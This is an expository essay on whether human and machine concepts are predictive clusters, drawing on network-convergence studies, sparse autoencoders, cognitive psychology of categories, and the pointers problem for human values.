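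Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the items so that the captions no longer matched the pictures, which meant that any remaining agreement had to be due to chance. They repeated the shuffle many times, each time taking the best match among the layers, and counted only agreement above the level that shuffled items rarely reached.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Most of the apparent convergence disappeared on measures that compare the whole arrangement of the points, including items that are far apart. On one such measure, linear CKA, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the nearest-neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched vision networks more closely on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart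 those neighbours are. The same pattern appeared when they compared language models with networks that learned from video.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), another study of the hypothesis, also reports that performance and agreement are linked only under the nearest-neighbour measure.

The finding that shared neighbourhoods survived supports the cluster account, because clusters are groups of neighbours. But comparing each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items can show only that two networks both put robins near sparrows, for example. It can't show that both group birds with other animals or agree on how typical a robin is.

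The comparison also partly avoids the problem of human text, because two of the five families of vision networks, MAE and DINOv2, learned only from images. MAE, for example, learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. If such a network agrees with a language model, the agreement can't come from both having learned from human text. It probably arises because people's writing reflects some of the structure visible in pictures. However, Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, which learned from captions, agreed more with language models, so learning from words seems to increase agreement.

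Networks might also agree because of the people who build them. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often want AI systems to think as people do, and may keep the designs that achieve this. They add that robotics has not shown the same convergence so far. A robot with unusual sensors, learning from data that no person selected, would be a much better test of convergence than two networks trained on what people post online.

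Other critics object to inferring from the agreement between networks that they are converging on reality. Huh and colleagues describe networks as converging on the probabilities of events in the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which defends a weaker claim, replies that representations can't converge on these probabilities because the probabilities aren't a representation. This seems mostly a problem of wording, since networks could converge on a representation *of* the probabilities.

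*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a harder problem, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose part of a network becomes active when it is shown a robin, but also when it is shown a painted wooden robin. That part might represent robins and sometimes be wrong, or it might correctly represent "robins or wooden robins". Counting what activates it can't settle which. Two networks could respond identically to real and wooden robins, and we still wouldn't know whether either has our concept of a robin. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses a representation in its tasks.

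### Translating without a dictionary

Networks trained on the same kind of data can agree far more closely. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated one text model's embeddings into another's without any paired examples.

Someone could line up two maps of the same city, drawn at different angles and without street names, if the pattern of streets was irregular enough. Jha and colleagues' method, vec2vec, does something similar with text embeddings, which are points with hundreds of coordinates. It learns from a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by the other. It is trained to find a translation that makes the first model's points indistinguishable from the second's, keeps the relationships between points, and returns each point to about where it started when translated there and back.

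To test a translation, Jha and colleagues embedded 8,192 new passages with both models. They translated each of the first model's embeddings and checked whether the second model's nearest embedding came from the same passage. Guessing would almost never succeed. The table gives the share of correct matches for some of the model pairs.

| Translation | Questions and Wikipedia answers | Tweets | Medical records |
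|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Granite to GTE | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| GTE to Stella | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The result in the last row is less impressive because GTE, Stella and E5 are all built on BERT, and their embeddings are so similar that nearly every passage could be matched without translation. Granite and GTR are built on models other than BERT, and almost none of their embeddings matched another model's without translation. Vec2vec's success with pairs that include Granite or GTR is good evidence that different text models arrange passages in much the same way.

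The method, trained on questions and Wikipedia answers, often failed on medical records. The models may differ more in how they arrange medical records, or the translation may not extend to unfamiliar text. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

Every model in the study learned from people's writing, so the models' agreement might reflect either how the world is arranged or how people write about it.

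### The same network taken apart twice

None of these studies identifies the individual concepts inside a network. To find them, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity by adding a few directions from a long list. They hope that each direction stands for one concept, so that the directions for "bird" and "red" might be active when the model reads about a robin.

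*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that such methods assume only a few of the variables behind the data matter for any one observation. Even if this assumption is true, they may not find the same variables every time.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders several times on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, which sets the numbers that training starts from. Autoencoders with about 131,000 directions each, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their directions across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found this inconsistency in three language models, at several layers and with several kinds of sparse autoencoder. TopK, a popular kind, was less consistent than an older one.

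This shows that the tool doesn't find a unique list of concepts. It doesn't show that different networks learn different concepts, because the language model was the same each time. The model might have a definite list that is too long for any one run to find in full, so each run finds a different part of it. Or there might be no single correct list. For example, one run might find a direction for robins and a direction for sparrows, while another run finds a direction for small birds and a direction for red breasts.

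Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the directions as a useful way to break down a model's activity, not as a complete list of what the model uses. A researcher who finds a direction for "bird" can still use it to predict what the model will do, but should at least check that the direction appears again with a different seed before concluding that the model has a separate variable for birds.

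## Concepts that do not look like clusters

Researchers who compare networks with people mostly use concepts of visible things, such as robins, tomatoes and chairs. People also have concepts of thieves, grandmothers, odd numbers and things to save from a fire. The members of such a concept may look nothing alike, so critics doubt that a learner could find such concepts by grouping similar things.

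Defenders of the cluster view usually reply that clusters can form over causes, relations and movements as well as appearances. But if anything can be a feature, almost any concept can be a cluster, and we learn little by calling it one. Under the probabilistic definition, we can test for a cluster by checking whether a thing's other features become nearly independent of each other once we know that the concept applies to it.

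### The raccoon that became a skunk

In 1985, Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that people's theories hold their concepts together. They used "theory" to mean a set of explanations, usually causal, that a person may never have put into words. For example, gills, fins and a streamlined body seem to belong together because people think they all help a fish live and swim in water. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts*, such critics found prototypes too passive, because a mind that only tallies features has little need to revise or reflect on its concepts.

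The psychologist Frank Keil tested this in 1989 by telling children stories about transformed things. In one story, which the video journal JoVE retells, a raccoon ends up black with a white stripe and has implanted glands that make it smell like a skunk. The children had to say whether it was a raccoon or a skunk. Other stories were about artifacts, such as a tire made into a shoe.

Asplin (1998) summarizes the results in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*. Children of all ages thought the artifacts had become something else. Five-year-olds tended to think the same about the animals, but nine-year-olds said the raccoon was still a raccoon. When the animal only wore a costume, even three-year-olds knew it hadn't changed, though two-year-olds did not.

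Asplin repeated the surgery study with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults, and added animals and plants they were unlikely to know. In one story, doctors turned a hoatzin, a bird that climbs trees with its wings, into something that looked like a goose. She also asked what its babies would be. The seven-year-olds usually said the animals and plants had become a different kind and their offspring would look like the altered version. Ten-year-olds and adults often said the animals and plants were still the original kind and would have offspring of that kind. They gave these answers as readily for hoatzins as for familiar animals. Older participants also gave more biological reasons and fewer based on looks.

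A simple mixture model would give the younger children's answer. Suppose 90% of skunks and 1% of raccoons have a white stripe. Seeing a stripe then multiplies the odds that an animal is a skunk by 90. But if a surgeon added the stripe, a raccoon would be as likely to have it as a skunk, so the stripe should leave the odds unchanged. The older children's answer fits a cluster account in which the species is a latent variable and the stripe is only evidence for it.

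But the learner has to know what caused the stripe to reach that answer, and a mixture model that stores only how common each feature is in each cluster doesn't include this. Murphy and Medin therefore seem to be right that people need causal knowledge as well as a record of which features go together. But causal theories aren't enough on their own either. Margolis and Laurence point out that many people know little about what makes something a cat beyond a vague idea about its genes, and they have the same vague idea about dogs. If their concepts consisted only of these theories, they could hardly tell cats from dogs, whereas clusters of looks and behaviour can distinguish the two.

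People who have never heard of hoatzins can't have stored the fact that hoatzins have hoatzin babies, so Asplin argues that they must infer it from a rule containing a variable: if an animal belongs to a species, its offspring belong to the same species. She thought the neural networks of the time couldn't do this, because they needed a separate output for each kind of baby and would have learned never to use the one for hoatzins. A network that can copy a word from its input avoids that problem, but her point still applies to lists of features. An animal cluster can include this regularity only if "has offspring of its own species" counts as a feature, and that is a relation between animals.

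### Correlations in place of causes

In *Conceptual Coherence*, Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors (2024) try to explain what holds a concept together without appealing to theories. They object that theories are made of concepts, so explaining concepts by theories may be circular. In their view, a concept is coherent to the extent that its features vary together. Their example is strawberries, whose colour, taste and size vary together, so the points that represent strawberries stretch out along a line, which we could call ripeness.

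They measure coherence by the share of the total variance that lies along this line, which statisticians call the first principal component. If there are n features with equal variances, and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the share is:

coherence = (1 + (n − 1) · r) / n

With three features and a correlation of 0.8, the score is 0.87. With no correlation it is one third, although Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors say that randomly scattered points would score 0. Because the score for uncorrelated features depends on how many there are, scores for concepts with different numbers of features are hard to compare. Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors also weight each feature by how much it matters to the concept, so someone still has to choose the weights.

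The approach does explain some results that seem to show that concepts depend on causal knowledge. In experiments that Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors discuss, people judged a bird that lives near the ocean and eats fish to be more typical than one that is white and eats fish, even though the features in each pair occurred together about equally often. People might prefer the first pair because they can see why a seaside bird would eat fish. Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors reply that living near the ocean and eating fish also go with diving and swimming, so the first bird might seem more typical because its features belong to a larger bundle.

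But correlations alone don't explain Keil's results. Everything a child can see or smell about the altered raccoon is typical of skunks, yet older children still call it a raccoon. Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors accept that causal knowledge matters, but think it matters mostly for experts. That seems too narrow, since ten-year-olds know very little about genetics but still give more weight to where an animal came from than to how it looks.

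### Pet fish

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a different problem, about how concepts combine. People think of dogs and cats as typical pets and of something like a trout as a typical fish, but their typical pet fish is a goldfish. If concepts are prototypes, it is hard to see how people could derive the prototype for "pet fish" from those for "pet" and "fish". Yet people can understand an unlimited number of new phrases, apparently by working out their meanings from the concepts they combine.

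Goldfish can be typical pet fish without being typical pets or typical fish. If a town has 900 dogs and cats, 100 goldfish and 9,900 trout in its river, goldfish make up 10% of the pets and 1% of the fish, but all of the pet fish. We still need to explain how someone who knows only the prototypes for pets and fish could work this out.

The psychologist James Hampton thinks that people combine two concepts by merging their lists of features and then removing the ones that clash. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, says that fish swim, have gills, live in rivers or oceans, and get eaten with chips, while pets have owners, need feeding, and are cuddly. Someone who combines these lists to think of a pet fish will drop the ocean, the chips and the cuddliness, and end up with something like a goldfish.

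His experiments suggest that people do combine features in this way, even when it leads them to break the rules of logic. When he asked whether a lift is a vehicle, 54% of people said yes, but 82% of another group said it is a machine that is also a vehicle, even though anything that is both must be a vehicle. Similarly, 50% agreed that a mushroom is either a fruit or a vegetable, but only 10% thought it was a vegetable and nobody thought it was a fruit.

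These results are awkward for Fodor and Lepore, because people don't seem to combine categories by the strict rules their argument leads us to expect. But they are also awkward for a purely probabilistic account, because in a mixture model the probability that a lift is both a machine and a vehicle can't be higher than the probability that it is a vehicle. The results fit better with the older idea that people judge membership by similarity.

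Hampton's account also leaves out how people know which features to drop. They know that pet fish don't live in the ocean because they know about houses and owners, and neither prototype contains this knowledge. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, in *Categorization and Concepts*, give another example where the parts aren't enough. Grey hair seems more like white hair than black hair, but a grey cloud seems more like a black cloud than a white one. Some phrases may have no prototype at all. People understand Fodor's example, "grandmothers most of whose grandchildren are married to dentists", without having any idea what such women are typically like. Clusters can provide some of what a new thought needs, but a learner also needs a world model it can reason with and a way to combine concepts.

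### Grandmothers, thieves and obstacles

A woman becomes a grandmother when her daughter has a baby, even if she is asleep in another country at the time. The grey hair, wrinkles and glasses that people may picture don't determine whether someone is a grandmother. Margolis and Laurence point out that Mrs. Doubtfire, a film character played by Robin Williams, only looks like one, and that Tina Turner didn't look like a grandmother even though she was.

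"Grandmother" is also a poor cluster in the probabilistic sense, and the definition "mother of a parent" captures it much better. Grey hair and wrinkles are correlated mostly because both come with age. They remain correlated among grandmothers, since some are 45 and others are 90. Knowing someone's age removes much more of the correlation than knowing she is a grandmother. A learner that studied people's looks would therefore have good reason to form a concept of old age but little reason to form one of grandmothers.

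"Mother" itself is less clear. The woman who gives birth to a child is usually also its genetic parent and the person who raises it, but adoptive mothers and surrogates meet only some of these conditions. A learner could treat "mother" as a cluster in which each point is a woman-child pair and the features are ways the two are related.

An obstacle might be a fallen tree, a locked gate or a flock of sheep. These have little in common except that someone wants to get past them. Here, too, a defender of the cluster view can let each point represent a whole situation, with a traveller, a destination and something in between. Travellers then tend to slow down, turn aside or go back, so a learner that has to predict how people and animals move would benefit from a variable for obstacles. Goldstone and colleagues mention an even more abstract category, metaphorical prisons, which could include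 both an unrewarding job and a relationship that someone can't end.

Clusters could form over movements as well as shapes. In Wentworth and Lorell's sketch, nouns refer to clusters of shapes and verbs to clusters of paths. A falling cup and a falling pebble may look completely different, but their paths both belong to the cluster for free fall.

The sketch also shows why a predictor would separate an object's shape from its path. If a cup is made of 1,000 particles, recording the position and orientation of every particle at 100 moments, using six numbers each time, takes 600,000 numbers. But if the cup is rigid, a learner can record the path of one particle, which takes 600 numbers, and the arrangement of the other 999 particles around it, which takes 5,994. Together, these are about 1% of the original record. The learner can then compare the cup's path with those of other objects, whatever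 their shapes.

*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* lists several gaps in the sketch. In a room with two cups, the current method finds a single variable for both shapes together. It also doesn't cover adjectives, adverbs or nouns for things that aren't rigid, such as water. Wentworth and Lorell would need to extend it from single paths to relations between several objects to account for obstacles. Thieves would be harder still, since a thief and an owner may carry a bicycle down the street in exactly the same way.

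Adding relations also gives the learner many more features to choose from. Twenty objects form 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples, and the objects in each could be related in many ways. Choosing relations by how well they predict could still favour the useful ones, but the learner would need strong expectations about which relations to try.

### Things to take from a burning house

Children and jewellery have little in common, but both belong to the category of things to take from a burning house. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied such categories, which people put together to serve a goal. Goldstone and colleagues note that members of these categories share few features and so support few inferences, though the inferences they do support may be very important. According to Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors, people also find these categories harder to remember.

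Barsalou argued that how good an example of a category something is can depend on how close it comes to an ideal, especially in categories that serve goals. The ideal diet food might have no calories, even if few foods that dieters eat come close. A prototype in the usual sense is an average, and the average diet food has more calories than the best one.

A defender can answer that a concept may be a direction in feature space instead of a clump, with better examples further along it and no need for an average in the middle. But this direction depends on what people want to save. A learner that predicted only how household objects look and behave would be unlikely to learn it, though one that had to predict what people grab when the alarm goes off might. The category also fits poorly as a probabilistic cluster, because knowing that something is worth saving hardly weakens the connection between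 crying and having arms, or between being shiny and being made of metal.

Barsalou suggested, more radically, that people build a concept for each occasion instead of retrieving one from memory. He based this on experiments in which typicality varied. People who read about a farm visitor milking an animal thought of cows and goats as typical, while people who read about a girl who wanted to ride one thought of horses and mules. Two people's typicality ratings correlated at only about 0.5, and the same person's ratings on two occasions at about 0.8. If he is right, there might be no stable cluster even for birds.

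Machery, in *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, thinks this goes too far. He argues that people who rate animals for milking and animals for riding are rating two different categories, and that a correlation of 0.8 suggests people do retrieve much the same information each time. He also cites one of Barsalou's own experiments, in which people read a sentence and then confirmed that something had a certain property. They took about as long to confirm that skunks stink after reading about a skunk's smell as after reading about a skunk sitting under a willow. But they were slower to confirm that someone can walk on a roof after reading about a renovation than after reading about a roof creaking under a repairman. So people seem to have some information about skunks ready whatever the context, and to call up other facts only when they need them.

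The low agreement between individuals still matters for the convergence claim. Rosch found a correlation of at least 0.97 between the average ratings of two halves of her group, which is compatible with Barsalou's 0.5 between individuals. If any two people's ratings correlate at 0.5, the averages of two groups of about a hundred people should correlate at 0.99. Rosch's figure is therefore good evidence that groups agree, but it doesn't show that any two students had nearly the same concept of a bird.

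### Odd numbers

In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman asked people to rate how good various numbers are as examples of an odd number, using a scale like Rosch's on which 1 was the best. On average, people gave 3 a rating of 1.6 and 447 a rating of 3.7. They rated fruit similarly, giving a cherry 1.7 and a coconut 4.8. But when the researchers asked whether it makes sense to speak of degrees of membership, everyone said no for odd numbers, while 57% said yes for fruit.

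People find some odd numbers more typical than others, even though all odd numbers meet the definition equally well. Differences in typicality can therefore occur in a category with a sharp definition. This undermines the most familiar argument for the cluster account, because finding robins more typical than chickens doesn't show that people's concept of a bird is a cluster. Hampton, who defends prototypes, agrees that typicality does little to settle the question. He adds that birds are an unusual case, because all birds share several features that set them apart from other animals.

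He relies on other evidence. He interviewed people about the meanings of eight category words and found that only four of the categories had any features that every member needed, and people couldn't tell which features these were. People also accept that a child's car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture, but not that a car seat is furniture. This would be a mistake if "chair" and "furniture" had strict definitions, but it makes sense if people check each pair for enough shared features. In another study, he gradually replaced the features of a church with those of an art gallery. As people became less likely to call the building a church, they became more likely to call it a gallery by about the same amount. But they were reluctant to put a mixture of two animals in either category, which fits Keil's finding that people treat animals differently from artifacts.

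A learner that knows the definition of an odd number gains nothing by also treating odd numbers as a cluster. Odd numbers do share properties that a defender of the cluster view could cite. They all end in 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, have odd squares and leave one over when divided into pairs. These properties are independent once we know that a number is odd, but only because the definition implies that every odd number has all of them.

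More plausibly, people have a definition of "odd number" and also a rough sense of which examples come to mind easily. Some psychologists have proposed that concepts in general have both a core that settles what belongs and a prototype for quick recognition. Margolis and Laurence object that if the core is a definition, the proposal faces the problem that most concepts don't seem to have one. That problem doesn't arise in mathematics, where definitions are easy to find. Logical concepts such as "not" and "every" are even less like clusters, because they don't sort things into groups. People use them to combine other concepts into new thoughts.

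### One kind of concept or several

Hampton concludes that there are several kinds of concept, which differ in what determines whether they are used correctly. For some, it is the physical and social world as experts understand it, and these concepts often have definitions. For example, astronomers changed both the definition of "planet" and what it covers when they voted to reclassify Pluto in 2006. For most everyday words, it is how other speakers use them, and these concepts usually have prototypes. A person can also have concepts that nobody else shares, such as one for a certain taste in wines.

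The same word can have meanings of more than one kind. In Hampton's studies, people judged a whale to be more typical of fish than its doubtful membership would suggest, and a seahorse to be less typical than its membership would. They seemed to defer to biologists about what counts as a fish but to judge typicality by similarity. Concepts can also change from one kind to another. Someone may notice a cluster and name it, others may adopt the name, and scientists may later find a definition.

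Law shows why people sometimes want a definition. When Hampton served on a jury in London, the judge explained that a person is guilty of receiving stolen goods only if they had the property, someone had stolen it, and they knew it was stolen. A jury that convicted people for being similar enough to typical offenders would make a serious mistake, however well it had learned the cluster.

Experiments on learning also suggest that people have more than one way of forming concepts. In a 1968 study, Michael Posner and Steven Keele made two random patterns of nine dots and showed people distorted versions of each. People learned to sort these fairly easily, and could then correctly classify the two original patterns, which they had never seen. But people find it hard to discover a rule such as "has at least two of these three features", even though it describes a simple kind of family resemblance.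 Hampton cites a review which found that learning rules and learning from examples involve different mental processes and brain regions.

Machery goes further and thinks psychologists should probably stop using the notion of a concept. He defines a concept as the information about something that people retrieve by default when they classify, reason about or talk about it. Psychologists have proposed that this information consists of prototypes, remembered examples or theories, and he argues that none of these proposals explains all the findings. In his view, concepts aren't a single kind of thing that one theory could describe.

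He also thinks that one person can have several concepts of the same thing. For instance, knowing that water is transparent and knowing that it consists of H₂O belong to different concepts if recalling one doesn't make it easier to recall the other. Two pieces of information also belong to different concepts if they lead to conflicting judgments and the person won't give up either judgment. People who expect a grandmother to have grey hair usually accept that a dark-haired woman is a grandmother when they learn that she has grandchildren, so the information about grey hair and the information about grandchildren can belong to a single concept.

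Hampton would rather keep the word "concept" and accept that it covers several kinds. In *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, Laurence and Margolis (1999) suggest another way to keep it, by treating a concept as a simple mental symbol connected to several kinds of structure. A person's symbol for raccoons could then be linked to a cluster of features, some remembered raccoons, and a theory about what makes an animal a raccoon. Whichever view is right, the claim that all concepts are clusters is too strong.

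The account works best for animals, plants, foods and materials, whose many features go together because they have common causes. It probably also works for familiar artifacts. Rosch found that people list many features that chairs share, although Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors expect a concept like "chair" to have low coherence because only a chair's function matters. If paths count as features, the account covers simple movements such as falling. It can cover disguised animals if it includes causes, and mothers and obstacles if it includes relations, but then those causes and relations provide much of the explanation. It adds little for grandmothers, odd numbers and legal terms, because definitions determine what belongs to these concepts. Many of the concepts that people use to say what they want from one another, such as theft, promises and consent, depend on relations or rules, so the account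 does not fit them easily.

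## Whether predictive clusters contain what agents care about

The value claim is that clusters include the things agents care about. It holds for a gardener who wants more robins, because a good predictor would have a concept of robins anyway. It may not hold for someone who wants people to keep their promises, because promises depend on rules and don't fit the cluster account easily. An argument for the value claim therefore has to cover things like promises as well as things like robins.

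The usual argument has three premises:

1. An agent wants things under some description in its world model. The gardener wants robins, not a particular pattern of light in her eyes.
2. An agent can steer only by what it can predict. The gardener can attract robins only if she can foresee which shrubs they will come to.
3. Clusters capture the variables that predict many things at once. Knowing that a bird is a robin tells the gardener about its song, its nest and its food.

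The conclusion is that what an agent cares about is a cluster, or is built from clusters.

The second half of that conclusion is a weak claim. An agent could want any set of combinations of its clusters to occur, and hardly any of these goals would match a cluster that another learner had reason to form. The claim is interesting only if goals are themselves clusters or fairly simple combinations of them, such as "many robins in the garden".

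The second premise also doesn't establish the third. An agent has to be able to predict something to steer towards it, but that thing may not help the agent predict anything else, which a cluster has to do.

Zack Davis makes a more modest connection between clusters and caring in a 2019 essay listed in LessWrong's *Carving / Clustering Reality*. He argues that something is a joint in the world because it "helps us think about the things we care about", in reply to people who think joints are joints only because we care about them. This seems right, but it makes clusters a means of pursuing goals. The same clusters can help agents with different goals, so nobody could work out an agent's goals from the clusters alone.

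### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth defends the first premise. People want trees, cars and other people to be a certain way, and they have to infer all of these from what they see and hear. Human values are therefore a function of latent variables in a person's world model. These values depend on the true state of those variables, not the person's estimate of it. We want other people to be happy, not just to look happy to us. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living a good life, even though they will never find out. People may also care about the happiness of others they have never thought about. Their model doesn't need to represent each of those others, because they only have to know how their actions would change things.

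These variables are parts of a model, however, and the world may contain nothing that corresponds to them. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to actually be happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy the wish. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means here.

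An AI system that tries to help a person may make bad predictions if it uses that person's world model. If it uses a better model of its own, the variables the person cares about may not be defined in it.

Asking people doesn't remove the problem. If the system shows them pictures of possible futures to rank, they can judge only by what they notice, so they will rank a future with mass graves on the news below one where the killings go unreported. The system might conclude that people want atrocities kept quiet. It could instead have them rank its possible actions, but people can't foresee everything an action would lead to, and some actions may not fit their model of the world at all. Someone from the Middle Ages would have had no basis for ranking proposals for genetic engineering. Watching what people do doesn't solve the problem either, because their choices don't show how much they value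 the happiness of people they can't affect.

Clusters may offer a partial solution. Wentworth points out that trees are a pattern found in many places, and that examining one tree tells you about others. Even an alien with a very different world model could discover this. If the person and the system have both found the cluster "tree", the system has something to connect the person's concept to. In his later work on natural latents, Wentworth tries to establish when two models must share such a variable.

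But someone who believes in ghosts also has a latent variable for them, and it predicts very little. So the first premise can be true even if a good predictor would lack many of the variables that people care about.

### Two species of mushroom

A cluster can predict many of an object's features without helping to predict the one an agent cares about. Suppose a learner records 20 yes/no features of every mushroom it finds, such as whether the cap is red. The mushrooms belong to two equally common species that always differ on all 20 features. The learner also records the result of a poison test. The poison occurs in 5% of the mushrooms of each species and is unrelated to the other features.

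Each of the 20 features is present in half of the mushrooms, so recording it on its own takes one bit. Recording whether a mushroom is toxic takes less, because the answer is usually no:

0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) + 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) = 0.286 bits

The learner can shorten its record by first noting which cluster a mushroom belongs to. The table gives the average number of bits per mushroom for four ways of doing this.

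| Clusters | Cluster label | 20 features | Toxicity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 0.286 | 20.286 |
| By species | 1 | 0 | 0.286 | 1.286 |
| By toxicity | 0.286 | 20 | 0 | 20.286 |
| By species and toxicity | 1.286 | 0 | 0 | 1.286 |

Clustering mushrooms by species saves 19 bits per mushroom, while clustering them by toxicity saves nothing, whether or not the learner already has species clusters, and gives it more numbers to store. A learner that only predicts therefore has no reason to form a concept of a toxic mushroom, even though toxicity is what matters most to someone about to eat one.

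The learner can represent toxicity without a cluster, but only because we put toxicity on its list of features. A learner that starts from pixels would have to find this feature itself, and it would have no basis for doing so if the poison explained nothing else in its data.

The better reply is that the learner's data are unrealistic. Poisons make people ill, and a learner that watches people eat will see it happen. Suppose someone eats every mushroom, and the record also includes ten symptoms, such as vomiting and jaundice, which all occur if the mushroom was toxic and never otherwise. Each symptom takes another 0.286 bits to record without a variable for toxicity and none with it, so the variable saves 2.86 bits per mushroom. That makes it worth having, though it saves much less than the species label.

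This reply probably covers much of what animals care about. Injury, hunger and death change a great deal of what happens next, so a learner that has to predict an animal's behaviour will need variables for them.

Predictive clusters are less likely to capture rare dangers. If only one mushroom in a million is toxic, a variable for toxicity saves about 0.0002 bits per mushroom, or 0.2 bits over a thousand mushrooms. That is too little to justify storing even one extra number. Yet a person might reasonably take care to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, especially if they eat mushrooms every day. The stakes affect how much a variable matters to an agent, but not how much it helps with prediction, which depends on how often the variable makes a difference.

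Consequences that the learner never sees are harder still. It might never connect a mushroom with an illness that appears twenty years later. A defender can say that concepts extend beyond the cases a learner has observed. A learner that formed a variable for pain by watching people nearby can apply it to people on another continent, just as it can apply "robin" to a robin it will never see. This seems right as long as pain made a visible difference in some of the cases the learner observed. But as Wentworth points out, people also care about differences between things that look the same, such as a happy smile and a fixed grin. If two situations never led to different observations, distinguishing them would not improve a pure predictor's predictions.

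### Values as something people talk about

Most people have never seen anyone die from eating a mushroom, but they know that some mushrooms are deadly because others have told them. People warn their children about poisonous mushrooms far more often than anyone eats them, so a learner that has to predict what people say would form the concept quickly. People often talk about what they care about, and this may be the best answer to the problem of rare dangers.

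According to one account of human values, which draws on neuroscience and machine learning, our values are mostly concepts that we learn from language, much as a language model learns from text. Large parts of the brain learn by predicting what comes next, including what other people will say. Because people constantly discuss what is fair, kind or disgraceful, a learner needs variables for these things to predict what people will say.

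On this account, people learn a concept before they come to care about it. A separate, older system in the brain learns from rewards such as food and warmth, and it largely determines what people do when they are hungry or in danger. When they are safe and well fed, its rewards are too infrequent to guide them, so they ask what they *should* do instead, and their model of the language supplies an answer. Praise and blame from others also attach good or bad feelings to the concepts themselves, until someone wants to be generous even when nobody is watching.

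These feelings also spread between neighbouring concepts. Someone who often hears two political positions mentioned together will come to represent them close together, even if they have no logical connection. If they already like one, they will tend to start liking the other. Defenders of the account think this explains why people who share one political opinion tend to share others, why propaganda can work by repetition alone, why people change their values when they join a new community, and why those values are often inconsistent.

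The account is speculative, as its defenders admit. Language can't be the full explanation, because a baby wants milk before it has any words. Even if the account is right about adults, it supports the value claim only for a learner that hears or reads what people say. The program in the garden, which has no access to conversation, would lack a concept of fairness. The concepts of a learner that does have access would also tend to match the values people profess, which can be very different from the ones they act on. Still, the account gives a good reason to expect language models to have concepts of what people value. Just as a historian can understand chivalry without being chivalrous, a system can have a concept of a value without pursuing that value.

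### Concepts as tools for getting rewards

According to a rival account based on rewards, animals evolved concepts because concepts helped them find food and mates and avoid danger. If so, a creature should group situations by what it can gain from them, and two situations should seem similar if the same action is rewarded in both.

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a learner finds out by trial and error how to get the most reward. A situation's reward is what the learner gets immediately, and its value is the total reward the learner can expect from then on. Standing outside a bakery brings no reward, but if the learner can walk in and get a bun worth five points, standing outside has a value of about five. Concepts that group situations by value would put "outside the bakery" close to "holding a bun", although the two look nothing alike.

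Supporters of this account cite a DeepMind agent that learned to play Atari video games and did at least as well as humans at 29 of 49 games (*Nature*, 2015). The researchers plotted how its network represented different moments in Space Invaders and coloured each point by its value. Moments with similar values tended to lie close together, including some that looked quite different on the screen. Some moments that looked alike but had different values lay further apart.

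This is expected, because the researchers trained the network to estimate the value of each possible move. It therefore gives similar embeddings to situations with similar values, as a language model does to phrases with similar continuations. The figure shows that a learner's clusters depend on what it learns to predict, but it doesn't show how much of a human or animal mind works like the Atari agent. Some people who discussed the figure doubted that the agent had concepts of a ship or a bullet. They suggested testing this by turning the game upside down, since a person would adapt quickly and the agent might have to relearn the game from scratch.

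Supporters of the reward account accept that people also learn without rewards. Children work out that a tall, thin glass can hold less than a short, wide one, although hardly anything they want depends on it. People are also curious and find it rewarding to understand things better, but they are curious about different subjects, which suggests that rewards still influence which concepts they form.

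### Models that only get values right

Researchers in reinforcement learning have turned part of this idea into a condition on world models, called value equivalence. A model meets it if the values it gives are correct, even if its other predictions are wrong or missing. In a simple form, the condition is:

value of s under π in the model = value of s under π in the world

This has to hold for every situation s and every policy π (a rule for choosing actions) that the agent might follow. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect reward. A model for playing chess, for example, doesn't need to include the colour of the table.

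The mushrooms show how different the resulting concepts can be. Suppose that an edible mushroom is worth 1 point to the eater, a toxic one costs 100, and leaving a mushroom alone is worth nothing. If the eater can't tell which are toxic, the average result of eating one is:

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05

The eater should therefore leave them all and score nothing. Someone who can identify the toxic ones can eat the rest, for an average gain of 0.95 points per mushroom found. Now suppose that two agents see the same mushrooms and each has room for only one yes/no variable. They will form completely different concepts if one wants the shortest record and the other wants the most points. The first will keep the species, which saves 19 bits and earns no points. The second will keep toxicity, which saves no bits and earns 0.95 points per mushroom.

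However, a model that is good enough for one goal may be useless for another. If a shopkeeper starts paying for one species and not the other, the second agent has to learn about mushrooms again. An agent with several goals needs a model that gives the right values for each, so the model has to keep more distinctions. A model that has to give the right values for every possible reward has to predict everything that could happen, because someone could offer a reward for any outcome.

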